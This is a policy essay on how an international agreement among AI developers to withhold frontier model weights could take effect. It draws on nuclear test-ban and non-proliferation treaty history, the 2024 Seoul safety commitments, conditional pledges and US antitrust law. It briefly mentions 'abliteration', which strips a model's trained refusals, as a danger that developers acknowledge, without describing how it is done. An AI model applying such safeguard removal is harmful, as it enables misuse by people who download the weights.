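The negotiators mainly cared about eight of them. Five were the recognised nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain. The other three were India, Israel and Pakistan, which were outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and able to build nuclear weapons. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) describes how China, Russia and Britain insisted that the test ban bind all eight from the start. China did not want India to become a serious nuclear competitor. Russia seems to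 have wanted to be sure that China would be bound. Britain's ambassador, Michael Weston, argued that requiring a certain number of countries to join would not guarantee that the ones that mattered did. He also expected a strict rule to reassure Pakistan enough to sign, which would isolate India and make it eager to follow.

In March 1996 Britain suggested a formula that covered only the eight states. Japan and South Africa feared it would legitimise India, Israel and Pakistan as nuclear powers. Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, preferred to be one name among more than forty. A list based on reactors included the eight without singling them out.

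India had warned for months that it would not join without a timetable for nuclear disarmament. In May, a draft said the treaty would enter into force only after the states hosting certain monitoring stations had ratified it. India then withdrew its stations from the monitoring system. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said that countries insisting on India's ratification "did not want the Treaty to enter into force".

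Some of them may have been bluffing. Johnson reports that a former American official recalled Russia privately proposing a treaty among the five nuclear-weapon states if the wider talks failed. If that is true, Russia would have accepted a much shorter list than the one it demanded in public. An AI developer could use the same tactic by insisting that a pact name a rival that has already refused to join. The developer would look cooperative without ever having to withhold its weights.

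### Thirty years of waiting

Tonga became the 179th state to ratify the treaty in July 2026, as CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) announced. The treaty still lacks ratification by nine of the 44 listed states, which OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* names. India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, arguing that this put it on the same footing as the United States. An agreement can therefore lose earlier ratifications while it waits for the remaining ones.

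Egypt, Iran and North Korea were not among the eight states that the negotiators cared about most. Yet any one of them could keep the treaty from entering into force, even if the other six holdouts ratified it.

Several holdouts are waiting for one another. Pakistan said in 1996 that it would sign when its regional situation allowed, which diplomats took to mean when India signed. An article from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation quotes a prediction that China would probably ratify if the United States did, but the US Senate refused its consent in October 1999. Egypt told a 2025 conference that the test ban could not be separated from universal membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Israel has never joined (Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*). A state could in theory ratify without waiting,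 since the ban takes legal effect only once all 44 have ratified, but it would give up leverage and might get nothing in return for decades.

The treaty has still achieved a good deal. Its monitoring system was only 60% complete in 2006, when 20 stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and SIPRI's *'Unfinished business' on the anniversary of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* notes that North Korea is the only country to have tested this century. None of these three countries had signed the treaty. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, reports that every signatory still complies.

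But that restraint has no firm legal backing, and nobody can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty enters into force. The United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing in late 2025, according to *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026).

An informal norm would work less well for model weights than for nuclear testing. North Korea tested its bombs without giving everyone else the design, but a developer that published its weights would give its model to every government.

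### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's three names

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 needed ratification by three named states, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States, and by any 40 others before it could take effect. The three it named were its depositaries, which keep the official text and receive ratifications. The treaty took effect in March 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature. China and France already had nuclear weapons but did not join until 1992, after most of the world had joined. Johnson thinks the treaty would probably never have taken effect if it had named every state with nuclear capabilities.

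She also argues that an easy condition can put more pressure on reluctant states than a strict one. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states. In April 1997, with the convention about to take effect, the Clinton administration persuaded the Senate to approve it by warning that the United States would otherwise miss out on important posts and decisions. When a treaty names the states that must join, a reluctant state on the list misses nothing by waiting, because the treaty can't take effect without it.

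The Non-Proliferation Treaty could work without two nuclear powers because each country that gave up nuclear weapons made the world somewhat safer, whatever the others did. Withholding weights has no such partial benefit while the best open-weight developer is outside the agreement. An AI agreement therefore has to name every developer that could make it fail by staying out, but the treaty's success without every nuclear power is a good reason not to name any others.

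### Entry into force in AI treaty drafts

The most detailed AI treaty draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), does not define in any of its fifteen articles when it would enter into force. Scher and colleagues wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Several of its deadlines run from entry into force, including the 120 days for moving large clusters of AI chips into monitored facilities.

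In practice the draft requires both the United States and China to join. They would be the first members of its governing council, each with a veto, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. According to the commentary, no agreement would be viable without both. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a bilateral agreement that other countries join later. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, gives council seats to the five permanent members of the UN Security Council but doesn't make any country's ratification a condition either.

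Scher and colleagues estimate that a pact between the two countries would hold for perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up, unless its members enforced it worldwide. The members would deny AI chips to countries outside the agreement, impose sanctions and, as a last resort, use sabotage or military force. Two parties might be enough to control training, which needs thousands of chips that few companies can make. Chip controls would do much less to stop a company from publishing a model it had already trained.

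Negotiators can leave the entry-into-force clause blank in a draft, but they should not wait until the end to negotiate it. The test-ban negotiators largely ignored it for more than two years, and by mid-1996 they had little time to change anyone's mind.

### The price of each veto

If n named parties each join independently with probability p, the chance that all of them join is pⁿ. When p is 90%, that chance is 81% for two parties, 73% for three, 43% for eight, 28% for twelve and 1% for 44. For an 80% chance that all twelve parties on a list join, each would have to be 98% likely to join.

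These figures are too pessimistic if some parties would refuse only because they fear their rivals will stay out, since a named-party list removes that fear. The size of this effect depends on how many parties would refuse for that reason.

| Share of refusals caused by fear that rivals will stay out | Chance that each party joins under the condition | Chance that all twelve join |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 28% |
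| Half | 95% | 54% |
| Four fifths | 98% | 78% |

The chance that every party joins can also rise if the parties follow a leader. Suppose Moonshot joins 90% of the time, and eleven other developers watch what it does before deciding. If Moonshot joins, each of the others joins 99% of the time. If it refuses, each joins only 9% of the time. Each developer still joins 90% of the time overall, but all twelve now join 81% of the time.

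Watching others in this way can also produce a deadlock if each party waits for another to sign first, as several of the test ban's holdouts do. During the test-ban talks, some delegations suggested letting a state make its ratification conditional on a particular rival's, but nobody formally proposed it. Developers could avoid this deadlock by giving their signatures to a third party, which would release them only once it had them all.

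Conditional joining doesn't help with a party that dislikes the restraint itself or wants payment for its signature. Suppose the agreement is worth 60 units in total to its twelve parties, and each demands 6 units for joining. Each demand is only a tenth of the total, but together they come to 72, so the agreement cannot satisfy them all, and naming any party that isn't needed adds another possible demand.

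### A sample list of AI developers

Every developer that could publish a model within five months of the frontier must sign the access bargain in the earlier example. A second group contains companies near that limit or that could soon cross it.

| Group in December 2026 | Developers | Required for entry into force? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish, or have promised to publish, models near the frontier | Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba | Yes |
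| Keep a frontier model closed | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta | Yes |
| Publish models about six months behind | Amazon, Thinking Machines | No, but invited |
| Could probably train a frontier model | ByteDance, Tencent | No, but invited |

Requiring eight signatures instead of twelve raises the chance of success from 28% to 43%. The four companies with closed frontier models would give up little by joining, and if each were 99% likely to join, the chance would rise to 63%. Meta might need more persuading than the other three, since it still publishes some of its models.

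All twelve companies are Chinese or American. Naming their two governments instead would give a better chance than the 43% if each government was more than 66% likely to join.

The second group poses a risk, because Amazon would have more reason to build a stronger open model once the first eight stopped publishing weights. But if the pact required Amazon's signature, Amazon could block it, much as Egypt can block the test ban, even though the pact would work today without Amazon.

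Somebody also has to keep the list up to date, since a company such as Nvidia could quickly cross the limit. The listed companies should not control additions, because one that regretted signing could keep proposing new names to delay its own obligations. An independent tester could apply the five-month rule on a fixed date before signing and publish the results. After that date, nobody could add a required name until the agreement took effect.

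Names cause few problems when the parties are states. The test ban treaty's annex still lists Zaire, which became the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1997, and UNODA's *History of the Treaty* includes the country under its new name among those that have ratified. Companies merge, split and close much more often than states do, so an agreement that names companies needs a rule for each case.

| Event | What could go wrong | Possible rule |
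|---|---|---|
| Two named developers merge | One of the required signatures can never arrive | One signature counts for both |
| An outside company buys a named developer | The buyer publishes the model through another subsidiary | The promise binds the whole corporate group |
| A team leaves to form a new company | It takes unpublished weights or training code but not the promise | Whoever receives them must accept the promise first |
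| A named developer closes or falls far behind | It keeps a veto but no longer matters | The tester removes it from the list |
| A newcomer reaches the frontier before entry into force | Adding it delays the agreement, and ignoring it weakens the agreement | It joins the invited group until the first review |

The rule for departing teams would be the hardest to enforce. A contract can cover files, but engineers also carry knowledge in their heads, and a broad ban on using it would stop them from changing jobs.

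### When a named party stays out

The test-ban negotiators considered several ways to avoid a permanent veto. The table compares the conditions Johnson describes with the ratifications up to July 2026. It assumes that the same states would have ratified under each rule, which is doubtful, since states that had not ratified would have faced more pressure to do so once the treaty was in force.

| Condition | Who proposed it | Met by July 2026? |
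|---|---|---|
| Any 30 states | Japan | Yes |
| Any 60 states | Australia and Indonesia | Yes |
| 40 states, including the five nuclear-weapon states | Sweden | No; China, Russia and the United States are missing |
| 95% of listed states, or 42 of the final 44 | United States | No; the highest total was 36 |
| Waiver by a conference after two years, once the five had ratified | United States | No |
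| Provisional application after two years, by decision of those that had ratified | Austria | Yes, if they had chosen it |
| All 44 listed states | Adopted in the treaty | No; 35 have ratified |

If the test ban had required only a set number of parties to join, it would have entered into force years ago. But an AI agreement with the same kind of rule could take effect without Moonshot. Negotiators need a rule that excuses a missing party only when withholding weights can work without it.

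Instead of naming developers, the text could require every developer with a model less than five months behind the frontier to join. This would automatically cover newcomers and most mergers. It would also let a newcomer stall the agreement, so the sample list applies the criterion only once.

The agreement could let the parties that have joined excuse others from joining. If they could excuse any one of the twelve named parties, the chance that the agreement takes effect would rise from 28% to 66%. If they could excuse any two, it would be 89%. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because an agreement that excused Moonshot would leave the lag at about three months. The members should be able to excuse a party only if the independent tester finds that its models are more than five months behind.

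Australia suggested a different kind of waiver, taken from the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America and the Caribbean a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Each state that ratified that treaty could waive the conditions for itself and accept the obligations at once, so no single government could hold the treaty up. Among AI developers, such a waiver would probably attract only companies that already keep their best models closed.

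The nuclear test-ban treaty has a weak version of a deadline followed by a conference. States that have ratified it can meet to discuss how to speed up the remaining ratifications, but they cannot change the conditions for the treaty to take effect. They have met every other year since 1999 (Global Issues, *UN chief appeals for countries to sign nuclear test-ban treaty*, 2021). A declaration prepared for the 2025 meeting expresses regret that the nuclear-weapon states that had not ratified had made no tangible progress since 2023 (website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025).

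An AI conference would need the power to make decisions. Six months after the text opened for signature, the developers that had joined could vote to excuse a missing party that met the five-month test, allow one three-month extension, or let all the signatures lapse. A majority should be enough, because requiring unanimity would give every member a new veto. No member should be able to withdraw before the conference, as Russia did from the test ban.

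Austria wanted the states that had ratified the test ban to be able to apply all or part of it provisionally, before it was formally in force. The United States objected that a provisional treaty would lack full legal force, so its members could not inspect a suspected test site without the suspected state's cooperation. Other delegations asked whether a state that had ratified but voted against provisional application would have to take part.

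The objections matter less if the provisional part puts little burden on members and is useful without full membership, as has been true of the test ban's monitoring system. AI developers could begin by giving notice of new weights and letting outside institutes test them. The duty to withhold weights would take effect only once all the required developers had joined.

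## What the 2024 Seoul commitments show

Twenty AI companies, three of them Chinese, have promised to hold back any model whose risks they cannot reduce to a tolerable level. They made this promise in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Each company's promise took effect when it signed, regardless of who else had joined, and there was no penalty for breaking it. The commitments are therefore the closest thing to a trial of collective restraint without a minimum-participation clause, although they require less than withholding all frontier weights.

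### What the companies promised

Three of the duties in the text, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), matter most for open release. Each company must:

- set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them;
- publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025;
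- not develop or deploy a model at all if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds.

The companies choose their own thresholds, with advice from their home governments "as appropriate". They can change their approach if they explain the change publicly.

The commitments mention weights only in a request that companies protect unreleased ones. But publishing a model is a way of deploying it, so the third duty ought to cover publication, and it could forbid a company from publishing a model that it may still host. Suppose a company sets its cyber threshold at 10 on some scale, and its new model scores 15 without safeguards and 7 behind the filters on the company's servers. The company can sell access to the filtered model, which is below the threshold, but it can't publish the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the filters. This reading fits the text,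 under which companies should consider how well their safeguards work against foreseeable misuse.

However, the commitments cover only frontier models, defined as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models, so the company could argue that the commitments never covered it. If an agreement to withhold weights used the same definition, it would miss most of the releases that can undo an access bargain.

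### Who signed

The UK government announced sixteen signatories in May 2024. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, three days before frameworks were due. The table uses the list of published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. "Open" marks the seven companies for which publishing weights has been central to distributing large models.

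| Joined | Framework published by December 2025 | No full framework by then |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta (open), Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral (open), Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute (open), Zhipu, now Z.ai (open) |
| February 2025 | Magic, Nvidia (open) | 01.AI (open), MiniMax (open) |

Several of the others have published some weights too, such as Google's Gemma models and Amazon's Ergo.

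Of the four open-weight developers an access bargain would need most, only Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba never did. Even Z.ai would have looked unimportant in May 2024, because it still kept its main model closed.

### Who published a framework

Twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories was among them. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

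Not every framework contains what the companies promised. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists which ones include capability thresholds and which include conditions for halting deployment or development. Combining those lists gives a steep decline:

| By December 2025 | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the commitments | 20 |
| Published a framework | 12 |
| Included thresholds and conditions for halting deployment | 8 |
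| Also included conditions for halting development | 6 |

The last six are Anthropic, Google, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Not all twelve frameworks can be credited to the commitments, because four companies already had one when they signed. Anthropic piloted the first in September 2023, and the other three were OpenAI, Google and Magic. Of the sixteen companies that signed without a framework, eight later published one. The deadline seems to have helped, since Meta, Amazon and xAI all published in February 2025 as it arrived, though xAI's document was a draft that it finalised in August.

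Two of the seven open-weight companies published a framework (29%), compared with ten of the other thirteen companies (77%). If openness made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this bad for the open-weight companies about 5% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because the group is tiny and others might classify the companies differently. The five open-weight companies that did not publish one are also all based outside the United States, and most are small. But Cohere, G42 and Naver are also based outside the United States, and they did publish frameworks.

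A company may also have a framework that it hasn't published. Mistral signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that signatories must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. Mistral may therefore have done much of the work and broken only the promise to publish it.

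### What the open-weight signatories did next

| Company | Framework by December 2025? | Later open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Yes | Muse Spark Open, October 2026 |
| Nvidia | Yes | Nemotron 3 Ultra, 2026 |
| Mistral | No | Mistral Large 4, late 2026 |
| Z.ai | No | GLM-5.3, August 2026 |
| MiniMax | No | M2, October 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | No | Falcon-H1, May 2025 |
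| 01.AI | No | Turned to building on DeepSeek's models |

Companies with a framework kept publishing weights, and so did nearly all of those without one. The frameworks may still have had an effect, since a company that shelved an open release for safety reasons might never announce it.

Meta's framework covered the company's own releases most extensively. Meta promised to stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and Meta could not reduce the risk. This threshold is relative, because Meta's model no longer uniquely enables an attack once someone else's model also enables it. Meta stated that Muse Spark Open met its thresholds, which is more than it did for the earlier releases that Özcan and colleagues examined, but Meta made that assessment itself.

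OpenAI went further with gpt-oss-120b in 2025. Before publishing the weights, it fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that the result still fell below its "High" threshold. The Seoul text seems to require this kind of test before an open release, and OpenAI showed that a company can do it.

According to METR, Nvidia has no capability thresholds or conditions for halting deployment in its framework, so its Nemotron models could not have crossed a threshold.

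Z.ai's compliance is the hardest to judge. Many frameworks treat the ability to build complete cyberattacks, which GLM-5.3 has, as a reason for stronger safeguards or a halt. But if Z.ai had still not published a threshold when it released the model, nobody outside the company could tell whether the release broke its promise. The same problem arises with any signatory that doesn't publish its thresholds.

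### What the missing terms did to compliance

The lack of a participation condition probably did little harm to the frameworks. One company's framework is useful whether or not its rivals have published theirs, so twelve are worth more than none. If the text had bound no company until all twenty had published, the eight that missed the deadline would have released the other twelve from their promise. Writing a framework also takes few resources for a large company, so neglect is a more likely reason for missing the deadline than fear of being undercut, and a minimum-participation clause removes only that fear.

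Withholding weights is different because the least restrained developer determines the result. If the eight developers on the sample list each promised unconditionally to withhold weights, and each independently kept that promise with the 60% probability at which Seoul signatories published frameworks, the chance that all eight would keep it is only 1.7%. However, the rate differed between closed and open-weight developers. All four companies on the list that keep their best models closed signed at Seoul and published a framework. Of the four open-weight developers, one signed and none published a framework under the commitments by the end of 2025. A restraint built like the Seoul commitments would therefore attract mostly the companies that give up least by joining.

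The eight companies that missed the deadline faced no penalty beyond some bad publicity. California has since added a penalty through SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. That is a small sum for companies this large, and Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Fining companies for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write vague rules.

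Many of the rules were already vague. Stelling and colleagues at the safety organisation SaferAI scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions, and most companies used phrases like "may consider" for drastic steps such as pausing development. Several companies measured risk relative to competitors, and some weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear explanation.

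The standard was demanding for a young industry, but a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. The British and South Korean governments could not have known this in May 2024, when few frameworks existed. Anyone drafting a new agreement can now build a common minimum from clauses that at least one company has already accepted.

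These scores measure documents, so they could underrate a careful company that writes little and overrate a careless one that writes well. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that outsiders often can't tell whether companies follow their frameworks. It names only Anthropic and G42 as having committed to commission reviews of their compliance. A restraint on weights would be much easier to police, because outsiders can see within hours that a company has published a model, whereas they can't see whether it ran a dangerous-capability test properly.

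### How other collective pledges compare

The White House began collecting similar voluntary commitments before Seoul, and sixteen companies signed them in three groups between July 2023 and July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies' public conduct against those commitments. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, scored higher than every non-member. The six members averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

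The Forum publishes technical guidance on keeping such promises, which may have helped. But its six members were also among the largest and richest signatories, and all signed in the first group, which gave them more time. The result is consistent with the Seoul record, where the same six companies all published frameworks.

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate AI safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China, which has government links. They promised to test their models for weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models and study frontier risks. These general promises don't specify when a company would withhold a model, and DeepSeek didn't write a policy that did until December 2026. Still, two important absentees from the Seoul list were willing to join a Chinese one, so a negotiator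 might do better with parallel texts that Chinese and Western companies each sign at home, provided that both contain the same release limit.

The White House sought collective promises again in September 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which covers internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The first version had no dates, but in December the companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model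 safety'*. The auditors do not yet have a deadline for finishing their work. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline. If all six comply, that will be some evidence that a small group with near deadlines is more likely to keep its commitments than twenty companies with a distant one.

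The Paris Call of 9 November 2026, which builds explicitly on the Seoul commitments, is the only one of these later texts known to address open weights directly. In the version published as the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers acknowledge the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, including by "abliteration", which strips out its trained refusals. They agree that it is important to address this danger while preserving the benefits of open-weight development. They also promise to build in ways of shutting models down, but only for operations within their own control, which excludes every downloaded copy. A developer could publish a frontier model's weights without breaking any of these commitments.

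Mistral signed the Paris Call 21 months after the deadline for publishing its Seoul framework. The published lists of signatories also differed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six countries and ten companies on the day of signing. The Dutch list, published a day later, added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, making nine countries, but had only nine companies because the Japanese developer Sakana AI was missing. The omission may be a clerical error, but in an agreement with a participation condition, the parties would have had to resolve it before they knew whether they were bound.

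*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google, Meta, the United States and China did not join the Call, which sets no shared risk limits. Google and Meta had both signed at Seoul and at the White House, so their absence doesn't establish that they would refuse a restraint on weights. The Call could go ahead without them because its promises on testing and incident reports have some value even when only a few companies make them. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign either, so even if the Call had banned publishing frontier weights and every signatory had obeyed, open models would still have been about three months behind the frontier.

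## Writing a conditional pledge for companies

Every Seoul signatory made its commitments regardless of what its rivals did. A *conditional pledge* binds a company only if the other companies specified in the pledge make and keep the same promise. Companies could write one without waiting for a treaty, but American antitrust law might stop them from carrying it out.

### How an assurance contract works

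Economists call this kind of arrangement an assurance contract. People pledge money towards something they would all enjoy, and they get their money back if the pledges fall short. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, analysed neighbours who want a streetlight. Each neighbour offers any amount, and the collector builds the light if the offers cover its cost and refunds everyone if they don't.

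Suppose the light costs 1 and two neighbours each value it at 0.6. Neither would buy it alone. If each offers 0.5, they get the light and each gains 0.1. Neither can gain by offering less, because then there would be no light. But if both offer nothing, neither can gain by acting alone, since one of them would have to pay 1 for something worth 0.6. The refund therefore ensures that a neighbour who offers 0.5 loses nothing if the other doesn't contribute, but it does not guarantee that both will contribute.

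Bagnoli and Lipman rule out the bad result by assuming that people avoid offers that could only hurt them. Nobody then offers more than 0.6, so an offer below 0.4 can never get the light built, and a neighbour loses nothing by offering a little more. Bagnoli and Lipman prove that neighbours who reason this way always build a light that is worth more to them than it costs. The proof assumes that everyone knows what the light is worth to everyone else, which is far from true of AI developers.

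A pledge to withhold weights is simpler in one respect, because a company either signs or doesn't. If the pledge takes effect only when every named company signs, a company that wants it to take effect loses nothing by signing. It might still not bother if it expected a rival to refuse. A government or foundation could encourage it to sign by promising each signatory a small sum if the pledge failed to take effect. But a company that opposed the pledge might then sign just for the money, confident that another company would refuse.

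Assurance contracts work less well when people can choose how much of something to provide. In another of Bagnoli and Lipman's examples, two neighbours each value a first light at 1 and a second at 0.7. One light costs 1 and two cost 2.3. Both lights are worth building, but to fund them at least one neighbour must contribute more than 1. That neighbour can cut the contribution by 1, lose only the second light, and end up 0.3 better off. Bagnoli and Lipman propose collecting for each light in a separate round.

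Developers choosing between a three-month and a six-month delay would face the same temptation to promise less, since the first three months of restraint would still hold. They could agree on the three-month delay first, then hold another round in which the extra three months would take effect only if everyone accepted them.

### A compact that waits for 270 votes

Some American states have already made a conditional pledge. Under the National Popular Vote compact, members promise to give their presidential electors to whoever wins the most votes nationwide, but only once they together hold at least 270 of the 538 electoral votes. Virginia joined in April 2026 (Lopez 2026, *Virginia joins a national effort*). Its 13 votes helped bring the total to 222, from 18 states and the District of Columbia, according to National Popular Vote's *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral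 Votes*. Virginia will keep choosing its electors as before until members hold another 48 votes.

Each state passes the compact separately, as the Washington Examiner's *Spanberger’s Virginia joins the campaign to end the Electoral College* (2026) explains, so supporters can win over one legislature at a time. Anyone can add up the electoral votes, which prevents disputes about whether the compact is in force. The compact also limits last-minute exits, since a state that withdraws in the final six months of a presidential term stays bound until the next president has qualified for office.

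The compact's goal is easier to achieve than a restraint on weights. Any combination of states with 270 electoral votes could decide the election whatever the others did, but no group of AI developers can ignore an outsider with a near-frontier open model. Even so, the compact is still not in force 19 years after Maryland became its first member. It shows that parties can wait safely, though the wait may be long.

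### A sample pledge

The wording below uses the eight developers from the earlier sample list and the six-month rule for releases. Each company would sign the same text.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Covered models | The company will not publish the weights of a model until the public has had access to an equally capable closed model for six months. The named tester decides whether two models are equally capable. The same rule covers any later file that improves a published model. |
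| Trigger | This pledge binds the company once Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Moonshot, OpenAI and Z.ai have all signed this text and an American law permits the pledge. |
| Proof of joining | Each company gives the named depositary a signature that its board has approved and that covers its whole corporate group. The depositary publishes all eight signatures on the same day. |
| Duration | The pledge lasts one year from the day it takes effect. If the companies and Congress do not meet the trigger within six months of the text's opening for signature, all signatures lapse. |
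| Release | The company's duty ends if a court or government forbids it to comply. It pauses, under an agreed procedure, if the tester confirms that another signatory has broken the pledge. |

The trigger depends on signatures, not on whether the other companies have already stopped publishing weights. If each company waited for the others to stop, none would stop first. All eight can sign without giving anything up, and they become bound at the same moment.

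Suppose the pledge opened for signature on 1 February 2027, Congress acted in May and the eighth company signed on 1 June. If Moonshot then finished a model equal to a closed one released on 1 July, it could publish the weights on 1 January 2028. If only seven companies had signed by 1 August, Moonshot would have lost no sales and would owe nothing.

Someone has to test each unreleased model to decide whether the pledge covers it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that companies give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees to check promises about the pace of development. A pledge on weights would require less access, because the tester could test each model in a few weeks before publication. It would be harder to find a tester that both American and Chinese companies trusted with an unreleased model.

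The one-year term lets companies leave on a set date without breaking their word. It also gives them a reason to hold back a strong model in the last months and publish it the day after the pledge expires, so the signatories should decide on renewal well before the term ends.

### Clauses that release a company when a rival acts

Several companies already tie their safety rules to rivals' conduct, but mainly so they can loosen them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to reduce its safeguards if another developer released a highly dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to confirm the release and judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

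Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar exception. The company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection, reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. It promised to acknowledge the total risk publicly and to press the US government for regulation. A February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry.

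In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind made a broader reservation. It said that some protections do much less for society unless every relevant developer adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. Meta's relative threshold, described earlier, has a similar effect. Companies revise these documents often, so a negotiator should check the current text before relying on any of them.

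Such clauses make sense because a safeguard at one company may achieve little once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But they let a company drop a restriction it has already accepted, whereas a conditional pledge leaves the company unrestricted until the pledge's conditions are met.

| Type of promise | Before rivals have promised anything | After all named rivals have promised | After a rival publishes |
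|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Binds | Binds | Still binds |
| With a competitor clause | Binds | Binds | The company may loosen it |
| Conditional pledge | Does not bind | Binds | Pauses if the rival was a signatory |

Suppose two companies compete for customers who want downloadable models. Each earns 6 units a year if both publish their weights. If only one publishes, it earns 12 and the other earns 0. If both withhold, each earns 8, including its share of the benefits of an access bargain. A company that unconditionally promises to withhold risks earning 0, because its rival would earn 4 units more by publishing alone than by withholding too.

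A competitor clause reduces the loss but does not remove it. If the company needs three months to confirm the rival's release and respond, it earns nothing for that quarter and 4.5 units over the year, compared with 6 if it had promised nothing. With a conditional pledge, it earns 8 if the rival signs and 6 if the rival refuses, so it never does worse by signing. The rival faces the same choice and can no longer get 12 by staying out.

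Competitor clauses are also easy to activate. In the earlier example of ten outsiders, there was a 65% chance of at least one damaging release in a year. If all eight signatories had such clauses, a single release could free all of them. Each signatory would also judge for itself whether the rival's model was dangerous enough to activate its clause, despite having a commercial interest in the answer. The sample pledge leaves that judgement to a tester. The pledge should also state that it overrides any looser clause in a signatory's own framework.

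### Why withholding a free product can look like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. The classic example is an agreement to limit output, because buyers usually pay more when sellers jointly offer less. Published weights are free, but they hold down the price of paid services. At the prices quoted earlier, a business that generates a billion output tokens a month pays about $10,000 for Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot and $20,000 for Claude Opus 5.5. Independent hosts can download Kimi and undercut both. If developers agreed to withhold new weights, those hosts would have no new models to offer, and Moonshot and Anthropic could both charge more.

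Courts condemn the most obvious cartels without considering their reasons. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. Safety is a weak defence under either approach. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because competitors may not justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

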